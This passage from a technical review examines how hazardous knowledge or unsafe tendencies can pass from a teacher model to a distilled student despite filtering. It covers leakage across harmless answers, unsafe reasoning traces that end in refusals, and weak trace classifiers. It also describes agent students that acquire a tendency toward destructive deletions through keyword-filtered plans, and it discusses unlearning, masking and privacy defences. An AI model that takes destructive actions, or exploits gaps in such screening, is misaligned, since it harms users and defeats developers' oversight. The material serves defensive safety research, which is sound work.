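In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on short statements about places identified only by number. One statement might give the distance from "City 50337" to Sydney as 16,900 km. City 50337 was Paris, but no statement named Paris or any known city within 2,000 km of it. Across five such places, the models gave the right city 56% of the time without writing out any reasoning. They could also use what they had inferred, giving the local dish a probability of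 57% when the alternatives were dishes from neighbouring countries.

Three exact distances are usually enough to locate a point on a globe. The researchers supplied about 5,000 noisy statements per place and did not test how few a model needs.

GPT-3.5 could not identify the places when the researchers put up to 200 of the statements in its prompt instead of fine-tuning it on them. A reviewer who asks a language model what a batch of answers implies could therefore miss something a student would learn from those answers, though a newer model that reasons in writing would probably do better.

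Models did worse on harder problems. After training on inputs and outputs, they could often write the definition of a simple function such as $x+14$, but they struggled with functions that combined multiplication and addition. When the data mixed two functions and named neither, models beat the baseline but did poorly overall. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to make such inferences in situations that matter for safety.

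GPT-4 outperformed GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both, so newer models may be more capable of this. Size alone may not explain the improvement, however. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) measures how well models extend a property from some members of a category to others. Models did this better with more pretraining, but among models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters trained on the same new data, larger models did it worse.

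GPT-3.5 also knew about Paris beforehand and only had to match a number to it. A filtered student could similarly identify the secret ingredient of the Orvane process if it were something ordinary, such as chalk. Scattered remarks about its colour, price and the quarries that supply it might be enough. If the ingredient is quenite, and that word never appears in the student's data, the student might infer some of the mineral's properties but could not name it.

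### Putting two learned facts together

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models on invented facts about who was married to whom and where each spouse was born. The models recalled the individual facts almost perfectly. When asked where someone's spouse was born, they usually answered correctly if they could reason in writing first, but did no better than chance if they had to answer immediately.

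This failure gives developers little protection, because many current models reason in writing before they answer. The tested models could also combine two facts without written reasoning when both had appeared in the same training document, or when one came from pretraining. A filtered student keeps most of the ordinary science it learned in pretraining, so it could often combine a newly leaked fact with one it learned then.

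Harmless answers might also help a student learn more from a hazardous one. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites experiments in which models learned more from a source when other training data agreed with its claims. If a student can recognise its teacher's style, thousands of accurate answers on harmless subjects might make it learn more from the few hazardous passages that a screen misses. The experiments did not test this in distillation.

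### Leakage summed over permitted answers

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure what a whole set of answers reveals instead of judging each answer safe or unsafe. Let $a^*$ be the correct answer to a dangerous question $x$, let $h$ be the permitted answers that someone has collected, and let $b$ be that reader's degree of belief. They define impermissible information leakage as

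$$b(a^*\mid h,x)\,\log\frac{b(a^*\mid h,x)}{b(a^*\mid x)}$$

The logarithm measures how much the reader's probability for the correct answer has grown. The factor in front gives more weight to higher probabilities, so a ninefold rise from 10% to 90% counts a hundred times as much as one from 0.1% to 0.9%.

Suppose one answer includes the fact that the owner of Orrin House uses the number on its old insurance plaque for everything he has to remember. Another answer, about the building's history, includes the number, 4172. A reader can infer almost nothing about the gate code from either answer alone. With both, the reader's belief in the right code rises from one in 10,000 to near certainty, a leakage of about 9.2 using natural logarithms. Glukhov and colleagues compare this problem with anonymised data, where a few ordinary attributes combined can identify a person.

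Their proposed safeguard limits the expected leakage of each answer to a small number $\varepsilon$, whatever the question and whatever the reader already believes. By this standard the plaque number is a serious leak, because some reader may know the owner's habit. They prove that $k$ answers then leak at most $k\varepsilon$, plus a term for dependence between the answers, which is zero in favourable cases. The proof assumes that the questions don't build on earlier answers.

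One way to meet the limit is to return the real answer with probability

$$t=\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\text{worst-case leakage of one answer}},\,1\right)$$

and a blank the rest of the time. Usefulness then falls to a fraction $t$ of its former level. If the worst answer leaks 9.2 and the developer wants 1,000 answers to leak no more than 1 in total, $\varepsilon$ is 0.001 and the teacher can answer about one question in 9,200. No developer could build a useful distillation dataset that way.

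A more sophisticated mechanism could do better, but Glukhov and colleagues prove that any mechanism with this guarantee limits what honest users can learn. Honest users lose the most when they want to know nearly the same things as the adversary. A student learning about dyes would lose much more than one learning French.

The guarantee is stricter than distillation requires. The developer chooses the prompts and so can avoid the worst possible question, and a student draws far fewer conclusions from its data than a perfect reasoner would. But the theory covers only the text of an answer, not the probabilities that come with it in logit distillation.

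### Skill in a neighbouring field

In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) trained open models on harmless-looking answers from a safeguarded model. They report that this closed about 40% of the capability gap between an open model and an unrestricted frontier model in a hazardous chemistry domain. A perfect classifier of individual answers would not have prevented this.

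Safeguards still made a difference, because training directly on harmful text taught the models more. The effect was much weaker with text from related but distinct fields, so a developer would not have to treat all of science as a risk.

It is harder to tell whether the models learned anything new. Developers have mostly trained open models on unfiltered text, so these models may already have much of the relevant knowledge and need only practice in applying it. In that case, the training elicited existing knowledge more than it taught new knowledge, and a student first trained on filtered text would gain less. Repeating the comparison in a harmless proxy domain, with one student first trained on filtered text and another on unfiltered text, would help settle this.

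### Whether a filtered student would gain as much

The closest evidence comes from chess. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained models on games without any checks, which are attacks on the king that the player must answer. At the first check of an unfamiliar game, these models ranked the move actually played above all other legal replies in 65–68% of games. Models trained on ordinary games did so in 68–71%.

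Training on ordinary positions had therefore taught the models most of what they needed to choose a good reply to a check, but not that they had to reply to it. A similar model, which had read games with checks but was never trained on the responses, put 48% of its probability on moves that ignored the check, compared with 2% for a fully trained model.

A model that has good judgement and lacks only this one rule can easily learn it. When Marosi and Antal put the withheld responses back into training, the most advanced models learned the skill with less than 1% of the text a new model needed, or 3–8% if the count includes the steps that restarted training. They also tested a scrambled version of the rule that was just as hard for a new model to learn. The already trained models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much text to learn it as to learn the real rule, so their earlier training had prepared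 them for this skill in particular.

A filtered student with a strong knowledge of general chemistry could be in a similar position. Harmless answers would improve its judgement, and it might then need only a few leaked facts.

Other results from the same experiments suggest that a student trained on filtered data would still gain less than one trained on unfiltered data. Models that had never trained on the skill needed 5 to 20 times as much text to learn it as models that had learned it and then lost it. Training on similar cases didn't always help. In chess, no piece can block a knight's check. Training a model on replies to knight checks raised its probability of a legal reply to such checks from 57% to 90%, but lowered it from 39% to 35% for checks where blocking was the only legal reply.

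Some knowledge gets almost no support from the rest of the data. Marosi and Antal also trained a model on a text notation for molecules, withholding the digits that close a ring of atoms. Where a ring should close, the model gave the correct digit a probability of 0.04%. Arbitrary details, such as the name "quenite" or the length of a step, are probably more like those digits than a choice between chess moves.

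### Limiting how much text covers a topic

A developer could screen the dataset as a whole with a topic quota, which limits the amount of text on a subject even if each piece is harmless. In the chess experiments, removing training on closely related positions, where a careless move would expose the king, cut the remaining data's contribution to the withheld skill by 63%, compared with 19% or 33% for random removals. A quota on the most closely related subjects should therefore do more than removing text at random, but the targeted removal still left over a third of the contribution.

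Marosi and Antal also derive what happens when a developer keeps only a fraction $f$ of the examples of the skill itself. The odds of a correct answer, meaning the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong, shrink to

$$\frac{f+\tau}{1+\tau}$$

of the odds for a model that kept every example and had made the same progress on other text. Here $\tau$ measures how much the rest of the data teaches, relative to the skill's own examples. Early in training, $\tau$ was about 0.15 for chess, so keeping 10% of the examples left 22% of the odds and keeping none left 13%. In the most advanced models $\tau$ was about 0.015, and the figures were 11% and 1.5%. A loose quota is thus a poor substitute for removing the examples altogether, especially in a capable student. The formula worked well for chess and for recalling capital cities but was much less accurate for several other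 skills, so a developer couldn't rely on it to set a quota for biology.

Quotas have two further weaknesses. A developer can count statements about City 50337, but can't set a topic quota for clues spread over many subjects. A quota also limits only the number of answers, so it doesn't control how much each one reveals through the teacher's probabilities.

### Training a trial student

The alternative is to train a small trial student on the finished dataset and test what it has learned. This works for any kind of distillation, because the trial student can train on the same probabilities or hidden states as the real one.

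Reading a dataset is a poor way to predict how training on it will change a model. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) asked machine-learning researchers to predict how small datasets would change a model's behaviour. The researchers were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A frontier language model was right in 86%, though much of its success came from often naming one behaviour that two-thirds of the datasets produced. The datasets came from a collection selected for looking ordinary but having unexpected effects, so readers might do better on typical data.

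The effects carried over well between models. Ye and colleagues first found them in a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and 72% of the datasets had the same effect on all five other models they tried, which had up to 14 billion. The share was 53% among datasets whose effects all their automated reviewers had missed. Some effects also disappeared when they retrained the same model, so a developer should run more than one trial.

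These were changes in behaviour, such as a tendency to sound distressed, and nobody can test for every possible behaviour. Hazardous knowledge is easier to test for because the developer knows what to look for. Marosi and Antal found that small models could also predict how much withholding data delays a skill in larger models, including ones with 7 billion parameters. But their method started from the progress of a large model trained on all the data, which a developer who filters the data may not have.

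A low score on a hazard test would not be enough to clear the dataset. Marosi and Antal compared models that all scored near the bottom on a withheld skill, and a model's score barely predicted how much text it would need to learn it. A trial should therefore include a relearning test, comparing the trial student with one trained on unrelated text.

Even this test could make the full-sized student look safer than it is. In the medical experiments in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtering became more effective as models grew, but according to Marosi and Antal, undoing it also takes a smaller share of the pretraining text. They attribute both trends to general progress, which widens the gap in the withheld skill but makes it easier to close. A small trial student may be unable to infer facts that a more capable one could. Some transfer also depends on a shared base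 model, so if the real student shares a base with the teacher, the trial student must too.

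## Audits of reasoning traces used for training

Developers often train students on a teacher's reasoning traces because the traces show how to work through a problem. A hazard classifier can screen a trace like any other text, but developers designed most classifiers to check short answers. A trace can be thousands of tokens long and can contain hazardous material that the answer leaves out.

### How developers make reasoning students

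The developer starts with many questions, mostly ones whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding problems. The teacher writes several solutions to each question, and the program discards those with wrong final answers. The student then trains on the remaining traces and answers as ordinary text, as in other sampled-text distillation, but the samples are much longer.

DeepSeek made the method popular in January 2025 with its reasoning model R1. It fine-tuned smaller models on about 800,000 examples, of which roughly 600,000 were reasoning problems and the rest were tasks such as writing and answering factual questions. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists six of the resulting models, which are based on Qwen and Llama and have 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters.

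DeepSeek's 2026 models use on-policy distillation instead, so the student writes the traces itself. Developers also distil agents, which are models that act by calling software tools. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) describes this as a common way to make agents cheaper. The student trains on records of the teacher's plans, tool calls and results, called trajectories.

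Discarding wrong answers could favour hazardous answers. If a question about a withheld subject gets into the set, the program will count a refusal as a wrong answer and discard it. Suppose the teacher refuses such a question nine times in ten and otherwise answers correctly. If it makes 16 attempts, there is an 81% chance that at least one correct answer will be kept. The developer can avoid this by screening the questions before giving them to the teacher.

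Training on traces can also make a student more useful to people with harmful aims. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared R1's 70-billion-parameter student with Llama 3.3, the model DeepSeek had trained to make it. On AIR-Bench, a set of 5,694 requests that break regulations or company policies, the student responded safely to 46.0% and Llama to 52.9%. When both responded unsafely, two automatic scoring models rated the student's responses more helpful. Llama probably had much of the relevant knowledge already, so these results don't show that the student learned hazardous facts from R1.

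### Unsafe traces and unsafe answers

A teacher asked for the Orrin House code might write in its trace that the code starts with 4, then give a harmless refusal as its final answer. Zhou and colleagues found real cases like this. When asked how to break into an organisation's network, R1 described several techniques in its trace before refusing. In milder cases, it identified the risk early and planned a safer response, but included some related general information.

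Several audits have scored traces and answers separately. In the table, "R1 family" means R1 and its distilled students.

| Prompts | Model | Judge | Unsafe traces | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench | R1 | GPT-4o | 51.5% | 48.4% |
| MITRE (377 requests for help with cyberattacks) | R1 | GPT-4o | 95.2% | 92.6% |
| WildGuard (810 prompts designed to get around refusals) | R1 | GPT-4o | 81.1% | 66.8% |
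| StrongREJECT (310 harmful requests) | R1 family | Llama-Guard | 57.2% | 36.5% |
| WildJailbreak (250 prompts designed to get around refusals) | R1 family | Llama-Guard | 44.6% | 43.0% |
| About 2,000 prompts from seven safety datasets | R1's 7B student | Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini Flash 3 | 17.7% | 18.0% |
| TRACE (1,993 prompts, 43% of them harmless) | Four versions of Qwen3 and Gemma 4 | Three language models | 46% | 45% |

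The first three rows come from Zhou and colleagues, the next two from Jiang and colleagues, the sixth from *Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026), and the last from *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Two of the four models in the last row had their refusals removed, which raised both rates.

Li, Hou and colleagues tested 15 models on 41,000 prompts each and found that traces were more severe than answers on average for every model, but the largest average gap was 0.028 on a scale from 1 to 5. These results don't support a general claim that traces are much more dangerous than answers. Some answers were also worse than their traces. One model, asked for recipes that might exist in a video game, planned a harmless themed list in its trace and then gave instructions for making weapons in its answer.

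A developer who checks only the answers can miss many unsafe traces, even when traces and answers have similar overall safety rates. On StrongREJECT, 63.5% of the R1 family's answers were safe, but about a third of those followed an unsafe trace. On WildJailbreak, about one in seven safe answers did.

These shares depend heavily on the judge. Jiang and colleagues chose Llama-Guard because it agreed with people on 88.2% of 272 responses, but that figure excludes 88 others that people found ambiguous. "Unsafe" also covers much more than hazardous knowledge. In *Chain of Risk*, misinformation was the largest risk, and discrimination and legal violations also scored highly. The cyberattack prompts are closer to hazardous knowledge, and R1's answers to them were nearly as unsafe as its traces.

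### Ordinary science questions

Most of these prompts were harmful requests, which a developer would normally keep out of a distillation set. Ordinary science questions could still lead to hazardous traces. For example, someone might ask whether steam or salt fixes dye faster, which gives the teacher no reason to refuse. The teacher might write in its trace that Orvane dyers use quenite for this, note that quenite isn't one of the options, and answer "steam".

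Ordinary questions are so numerous that even a very low rate of hazardous remarks could matter. Suppose a set of 800,000 examples includes 800 harmful requests. At the StrongREJECT rate, about 180 of them would have an unsafe trace and a safe answer. If one ordinary question in 4,000 led to a hazardous remark, that would add about 200 more examples.

The audits don't establish the rate for ordinary science questions. *TRACE* includes harmless prompts from real conversations, but its overall rates also cover harmful requests. A better audit would take questions from a distillation set and have experts look for withheld facts in the traces.

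### Screening the whole trace

Classifiers tend to do worse on traces than on answers. *ReasoningShield* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested six existing tools on 800 answers and 800 traces from four commercial models. About half of each set was unsafe. The paper lists results for three of the models, and every tool had a lower F1 score on each model's traces than on its answers. The largest drop was 35.2 points, for the first version of Llama-Guard on traces from Grok-3.

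Wu and colleagues found a smaller gap across 18 classifiers, which averaged an F1 of 70.5% on answers and 66.3% on traces. The classifier that did best on traces missed 13.7% of unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 15.8% of safe ones. With a recall of about 86%, it would let through nearly three times as much unsafe text as a screen with 95% recall.

Reasoning traces are hard to audit partly because they are long. Li, Wang and colleagues describe answers of up to about 500 tokens and traces of more than 3,000. Traces also contain false starts and contradictions, and a classifier may miss a hazardous passage in the middle of a trace because the conclusion is safe.

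Checking a trace in shorter windows improved existing classifiers, but the best scored an F1 of only 85.3%. A model that Li, Wang and colleagues trained to judge whole traces scored 92.5%. It also scored 89.7% on traces of around 10,000 tokens, so length alone doesn't prevent accurate screening. However, its average score fell from 91.8% on traces from open models whose traces it had trained on to 81.4% on traces from commercial models.

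Checking a trace in windows also creates more chances for a false alarm. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless windows and its mistakes are independent, it will flag about 18% of harmless 20-window traces. The developer would lose long traces most often, and those may show how to solve the hardest problems.

Jiang and colleagues used a stricter rule to make a training set of screened traces. R1's 70-billion-parameter student wrote five responses to each instruction. They kept the instruction only if Llama-Guard passed all five, then picked one of the five at random. If the classifier's mistakes were independent, this rule would cut the chance of a hazardous answer entering the training data from 4.5% to about 0.002% in the earlier example, where the teacher gives a hazardous answer 90% of the time. But a classifier that misses a hazard once will often miss it again when the same teacher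 repeats it.

### Cutting, rewriting and summarising

A developer could cut the hazardous passages out of a trace instead of discarding the whole trace, but would have to find all of them. Wu and colleagues compared the words in classifiers' explanations with the passages that annotators had marked as evidence. The best overlap score on traces was only 14.9%, though some of the mismatch could come from classifiers paraphrasing the text. In *ReasoningShield*, human reviewers found relevant evidence in the model's analyses of 89.2% of 120 risky traces. But identifying one hazardous passage is much easier than finding every passage that should be removed.

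*HarmThoughts* (2026) could help developers train more precise auditing tools. It labels each sentence in 1,565 harmful and 452 partially harmful reasoning traces by its role in moving towards or away from compliance with a harmful request. Because the labels focus on compliance, they may not help detect a stray hazardous fact in the solution to an ordinary problem.

Cutting a passage from a trace can also leave clues, because later steps may depend on the missing fact and a student might infer it from them. In logit distillation, the developer would also need to remove the teacher's probabilities just before the cut, since they could reveal how the removed passage began.

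A developer could instead have another model rewrite the passage. Dang and colleagues tried a simple version of this with a teacher that tended to give every user full access to files. They replaced each command that granted full access in the teacher's trajectories with a more restrictive one. The student still chose full access first on two of the 26 tasks where it changed permissions, while the original model never did. Two cases are too few to show that the tendency survived rewriting.

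Replacing a command is also easier than rewriting a scientific argument. Removing a necessary fact may make the solution invalid. Changing the fact to a false one may still teach a model the surrounding subject, as seems to have happened with O'Brien and colleagues' falsified biology documents.

Training on summaries would remove many of the abandoned ideas and give the classifier less text to check, but it could also remove the intermediate steps that make traces useful. Jiang and colleagues tested a more extreme change by further training R1's students on responses that had no traces. GPT-3.5 wrote these responses, using the same 40,000 instructions as the dataset with traces. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter student.

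| Further training | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Safe responses (StrongREJECT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.3% | 83.4% | 36.4% |
| GPT-3.5 answers without traces | 14.5% | 79.4% | 95.2% |
| Screened traces and answers | 39.6% | 83.6% | 53.4% |

Training without traces made the student much safer but cut its score on this programming test by more than half. The 8-billion-parameter student showed a similar trade-off. Scores on two easier programming tests rose. Some of the loss could come from GPT-3.5's style or weaker reasoning. Summaries would preserve more of the reasoning, so they might lower the score less. A developer could also use summaries only for sensitive subjects and keep full traces for everything else.

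### Filtered agent trajectories

Dang and colleagues tested whether an unsafe tendency could pass through screened trajectories. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 150 tasks where deleting a file, account or record was the right response. This teacher then wrote 400 short plans for tasks that didn't call for deletion. The researchers discarded any plan that named a destructive tool or matched a pattern such as "delete", "remove" or "purge". The student started from the same Llama model and trained only on the remaining plans.

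The test used 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where the student could choose a destructive or a reversible action. In the single-step version, the student only wrote a plan. In the multi-step version, it could investigate first, and its tool calls took effect in a simulated environment. One control student learned from a teacher trained on the same 150 tasks in the same format, but with reversible actions in place of deletion.

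| Model | Destructive action first, single-step | Destructive action first, multi-step | Multi-step runs ending in destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Control with reversible actions | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

In the single-step version, the student's first action was destructive 34.3 percentage points more often than the original model's. Some of this increase came from learning to act immediately, since the rate also rose, to 16.4%, in a student whose teacher was trained on random harmless tasks. The multi-step result is stronger evidence that the destructive tendency itself transferred, because the student was 20.0 points above the control even when it could investigate first.

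The size of the effect is very uncertain. Three training runs gave single-step rates of 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8%. The filter had left 64, 245 and 127 plans across the runs, so the students had little data, and the amount varied. A language model then checked the remaining plans and removed only one. Students trained after this check averaged 41.8%, so the check did not stop the transfer. Removing that one plan raised the lowest run from 8.8% to 27.8%, which shows that the results were sensitive to small changes.

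Dang and colleagues couldn't identify what carried the tendency. The filter removed so many plans that the selection of remaining tasks might itself have revealed something about the teacher, though the effect also appeared in Qwen models with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, where the filter kept most plans. The teacher's plans averaged only about 9 to 14 words, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often long reasoning traces pass on such tendencies.

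The student also acquired a behaviour rather than new knowledge. It could already delete things, and its prompts listed the destructive tools, so training only had to change which tool it used. An experimenter could test whether knowledge transfers by training the teacher on an invented command that the student has never seen, removing every mention of it from the trajectories, and checking whether the student can still produce it after training on them.

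## Trials of cleaning the teacher or its signal

Two alternatives to text screening are to suppress hazardous knowledge in the teacher before distillation and to alter the teacher's outputs before the student trains on them. The best results so far have come from cleaning the teacher, though mostly in tests on very small models.

### Suppressing knowledge before distillation

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* used Korean and arithmetic as stand-ins for hazardous knowledge. The Korean teacher had about 100 million parameters and was trained on 2 billion tokens, half English and half Korean. A filtered model of the same size was trained only on the English half. The arithmetic teacher had about 300 million parameters and learned all four operations, while its filtered model learned only addition and subtraction.

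To create an ideal case of unlearning, the experimenters first trained the original Korean-speaking model to match the filtered model's probabilities on English and Korean text until they were almost the same. The original model then behaved as if it had never seen Korean, but fine-tuning restored its Korean much faster than the filtered model could learn the language. A new student with random starting weights, trained on the same probabilities, learned Korean about as slowly as the filtered model did. Since the two students' outputs were nearly identical, the original model must have kept some of its Korean in its weights.

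The main experiments used teachers suppressed by ordinary unlearning methods, because a developer who already had a filtered model would not need to unlearn anything. GradDiff raises the loss on unwanted text and lowers it on wanted text. MaxEnt trains the model to spread its probability evenly over the vocabulary on unwanted text. RMU pushes the model's hidden states on unwanted text in a random direction and keeps those on other text close to their original values. The experimenters distilled each suppressed model into a student with random weights, using full probabilities and forward KL.

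The distillation text was not screened. Half of it was Korean, and in the arithmetic runs it included multiplication and division. The student read about a billion tokens of Korean, but it was trained to match the suppressed teacher's probabilities, never the actual next words. With MaxEnt, those probabilities contained almost no information about Korean. The teacher's loss on Korean rose from 3.5 to 12.4, close to the 12.5 expected from a model that gives the same probability to every token in its vocabulary of about 256,000. Its loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99.

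In the relearning tests, the experimenters fine-tuned each model for 500 steps, on about 8 million tokens for Korean and 2 million for arithmetic. They tried ten learning rates and kept the attacker's best result at every point. The students relearned much more slowly than their suppressed teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as the filtered model. Training on a suppressed teacher's full probabilities did not pass the unwanted ability to a new student, even on text where that ability would have been most visible.

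The result was weakest for RMU on arithmetic. The RMU teacher still solved 6.8% of multiplication and division problems, against 1.3% for the MaxEnt teacher. It also did worse on the skill it was meant to keep, solving 62% of addition and subtraction problems against 80%. The experimenters suggest that the student did worse because its teacher did. This makes sense if a student learns whatever remains in the teacher's probabilities.

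### Starting from a damaged copy

Training a new student from scratch takes about as much computation as pretraining. The experimenters' cheaper method, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), starts the student from a damaged copy of the suppressed teacher:

$$\theta_{\text{start}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}}+\alpha\beta N$$

Here $\theta$ stands for a model's weights and $N$ for a set of random starting weights. The number $\alpha$ sets how much of the teacher to discard, and $\beta$ scales the random weights. The student starts as an exact copy of the teacher when $\alpha$ is 0, and as a new network when $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1.

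The main experiments set $\beta$ to 0.1. With $\alpha$ at 0.6, a teacher weight of 0.5 and a random weight of 0.05 combine to give $0.4\times0.5+0.6\times0.1\times0.05=0.203$. Shrinking the teacher's weight causes nearly all the damage, which fits the finding that $\alpha$ mattered much more than $\beta$.

Distillation then repairs the copy until it reaches 95% of the teacher's performance on wanted material. Higher values of $\alpha$ made relearning harder, but repair took more computation. An $\alpha$ of 0.2 was enough to help with Korean, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data did. It used 60–80% of the computation that retraining took and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

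A developer starting from scratch would save little by avoiding the labels, since filters like O'Brien's don't take much compute to run. UNDO is more useful to a developer who already has an unfiltered teacher and plans to distil it anyway.

The test on hazardous knowledge was less convincing. The experimenters suppressed biology or cyber knowledge in Gemma-2-2B, applied UNDO with an $\alpha$ of 0.25 and no noise, and repaired the model by training it on 300 million tokens of web text, Wikipedia and model-written chat. The resulting model resisted relearning better than models that had only undergone unlearning. However, it lost an average of 4.88 percentage points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and other defences achieved similar trade-offs. With an $\alpha$ of 0.6, its MMLU score fell to 25%, the level of guessing.

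The experimenters blame too little training, since 300 million tokens is only 0.015% of the text used to pretrain Gemma. A developer with more computation might get better results. But this student started with three-quarters of every teacher weight, so the test doesn't show what a student trained from scratch would learn from a teacher whose hazardous knowledge had been suppressed.

### Why other students learned more

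These results seem to conflict with experiments in which students learned memorized labels or an unfamiliar function from a teacher's probabilities. The main difference is that those teachers had not been through unlearning.

| Experiment | Teacher | Student's starting weights | Distillation text | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean and arithmetic (*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*) | Suppressed | Random | Included the unwanted subject | Speed of relearning | Close to a filtered model in the best cases |
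| Random labels in small networks (Behrens and Zdeborová) | Not suppressed | Separate from the teacher's | Other memorized items | Accuracy on withheld items | Up to 100% |
| Random network (*Beyond Owls*) | Not suppressed | Same base as the teacher | Unrelated words, with flagged tokens masked | $R^2$ on the network's outputs | 0.38 at best |

Using a new student is not enough to prevent leakage, because leakage occurred in the random-label experiments even though those students didn't start from their teacher's weights. The teacher's probabilities also have to stop depending on the unwanted knowledge, at least for the text used in distillation.

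That was easy to arrange with Korean, because the texts used for unlearning and distillation came from the same collection. It was harder with hazardous knowledge. When the experimenters unlearned directly from the WMDP documents, methods other than RMU often reached a low loss without generalising to the test questions. The experimenters suspect that these methods exploited superficial differences between the hazardous and harmless documents. Rewriting both sets as questions and answers helped.

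After unlearning, a teacher could stop predicting "quenite" in technical papers but still give it a probability of 0.2 after "The Orvane process uses". Unlearned models often keep knowledge that doesn't appear in their most likely answers, so a developer should check the teacher's probabilities on harmless text about related subjects before distilling it.

### Masking flagged tokens

A developer who can't clean the teacher can edit its probabilities. Masking removes a set $B$ of flagged tokens and rescales the rest:

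$$q'(v)=\frac{q(v)}{1-q(B)}\quad\text{for } v\notin B$$

If the developer masks "quenite" after "The Orvane process uses", the probability of "steam" rises from 50% to 62.5% and that of "salt" from 15% to about 19%. As with truncation, the effect on the student's probability for "quenite" depends on whether the developer masks both models' distributions or only the teacher's. Either way, the student loses little else when the list of flagged tokens is short.

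A fixed list of tokens to mask can't distinguish dangerous uses of a word from ordinary ones. In a hazardous procedure, the important token might be "salt" or "nine". If the tokenizer splits off the "qu" in "quenite", masking "qu" everywhere would also affect "quartz" and "quick".

The developer could instead append each likely next token to the text and run a hazard classifier on the result. For 100 candidates at each of a billion positions, that would take 100 billion classifier calls. The classifier would still miss a hazard that becomes recognisable only after several more tokens.

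Masking can also fail when the list contains the right word, because that word's row in the output matrix overlaps with the rows of other tokens. In one of Madl's tests on Pythia-410M, the student's probability for a masked word that its teacher favoured rose to 0.49. It was 0.33 when Madl also masked the word's five nearest neighbours, 0.21 with 20 neighbours and 0.03 with 100. Masking the same number of unrelated tokens of similar frequency made no difference.

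A mask with 100 neighbours for every term on O'Brien's keyword list could have more than 600,000 entries, while Pythia's vocabulary has only about 50,000 tokens. Many entries would be duplicates, but the mask could still cover a large share of ordinary words.

Madl also tried a public blocklist of 403 offensive terms, 55 of which were single tokens. When a teacher favoured one of five listed words, its student still became 1,000 to 100,000 times as likely to use that word. Madl chose those five because the list contained few of their neighbours, so the leak could be smaller for a typical listed word.

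These results probably overstate the risk for withheld facts. Most of the experiments used random tokens for distillation, and the increase was about a third as large on natural text with the favoured word deleted. For names made of several tokens, only the first token became more likely, and the student got no better at completing the name. The favoured words had also appeared in the students' pretraining data. If "quenite" had never appeared there, pretraining would not have placed it near other minerals in the student's output matrix, so raising the probability of those minerals should do less to raise that of "quenite".

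Masking is still not a complete defence, since the student in the random-network experiment learned from probabilities that the experimenters had already masked.

### Truncation, temperature and precision

Deleting small probabilities reduced leakage in small classifiers, but top-k truncation would keep "quenite" wherever it ranks near the top. Madl argues that truncation would also keep most of the similar words that transmit a masked preference.

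Lowering the temperature removes more. As it approaches zero, only the teacher's most likely token remains. After "The Orvane process uses", the target would be "steam", and "quenite" would disappear. The developer could also check each position with a hazard classifier, because there would be only one target token to add to the preceding text. But the student would learn nothing about the teacher's other choices, and learning about them is the main reason to use logits.

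Even training on only the teacher's most likely tokens did not stop students from learning preferences for masked words. Across six preferences, these students gave the favoured word an average probability of 0.51, compared with 0.55 for students trained on full probabilities. The preference had changed which other words the teacher ranked first.

Low-precision training worked better in the same experiments. When Madl stored the student's weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, the probability of the masked word fell from 0.51 to 0.04 in Pythia and from 0.79 to 0.16 in Qwen. The format rounds away many of the small weight changes that pass on the preference. Standard mixed-precision training, which keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, gave no protection. Low precision barely reduced the transfer of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. A developer couldn't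 rely on rounding to remove a fact, because repeated pushes of 0.2 on the same word would soon add up to a change large enough to survive the rounding.

### Noise with a privacy guarantee

Adding random noise to the teacher's logits makes any one position less informative, but the student can average the noise away over many similar passages. Differential privacy, a stricter version, requires that adding or removing any one training document change the probability of every possible output by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. A small $\varepsilon$ means the output reveals little about any one document.

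PATE (private aggregation of teacher ensembles) applies this idea to distillation. The developer splits the training documents among many teachers, so that only one teacher trains on each document. The teachers vote on each answer, and the developer adds noise to the vote counts before picking the winner. The student trains only on the winning answers.

Suppose there are 100 teachers and only two documents mention "quenite". At most two teachers can learn the word, and noise will easily hide two votes. If 500 documents mention it, nearly every teacher may learn it, and "quenite" could win the vote despite the noise.

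The guarantee also weakens as the number of documents grows. With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, removing one document changes the probability of any output by at most about 1%, but removing 500 could change it by a factor of up to $e^{5}$, or about 148. Every answer also uses up some of the protection. Under the simplest accounting, a million answers at this setting add up to an $\varepsilon$ of 10,000, which guarantees almost nothing. More careful accounting gives lower totals, but distilling a language model requires an answer at every token.

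PATE therefore protects rare details found in individual documents much better than it protects subjects that many documents discuss. It is also expensive, because the developer has to train 100 teachers, each on one-hundredth of the data. Giving all the hazardous documents to a single teacher would limit their influence to one vote, but a developer who could find all those documents could leave them out instead.

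### Erasing a concept from hidden states

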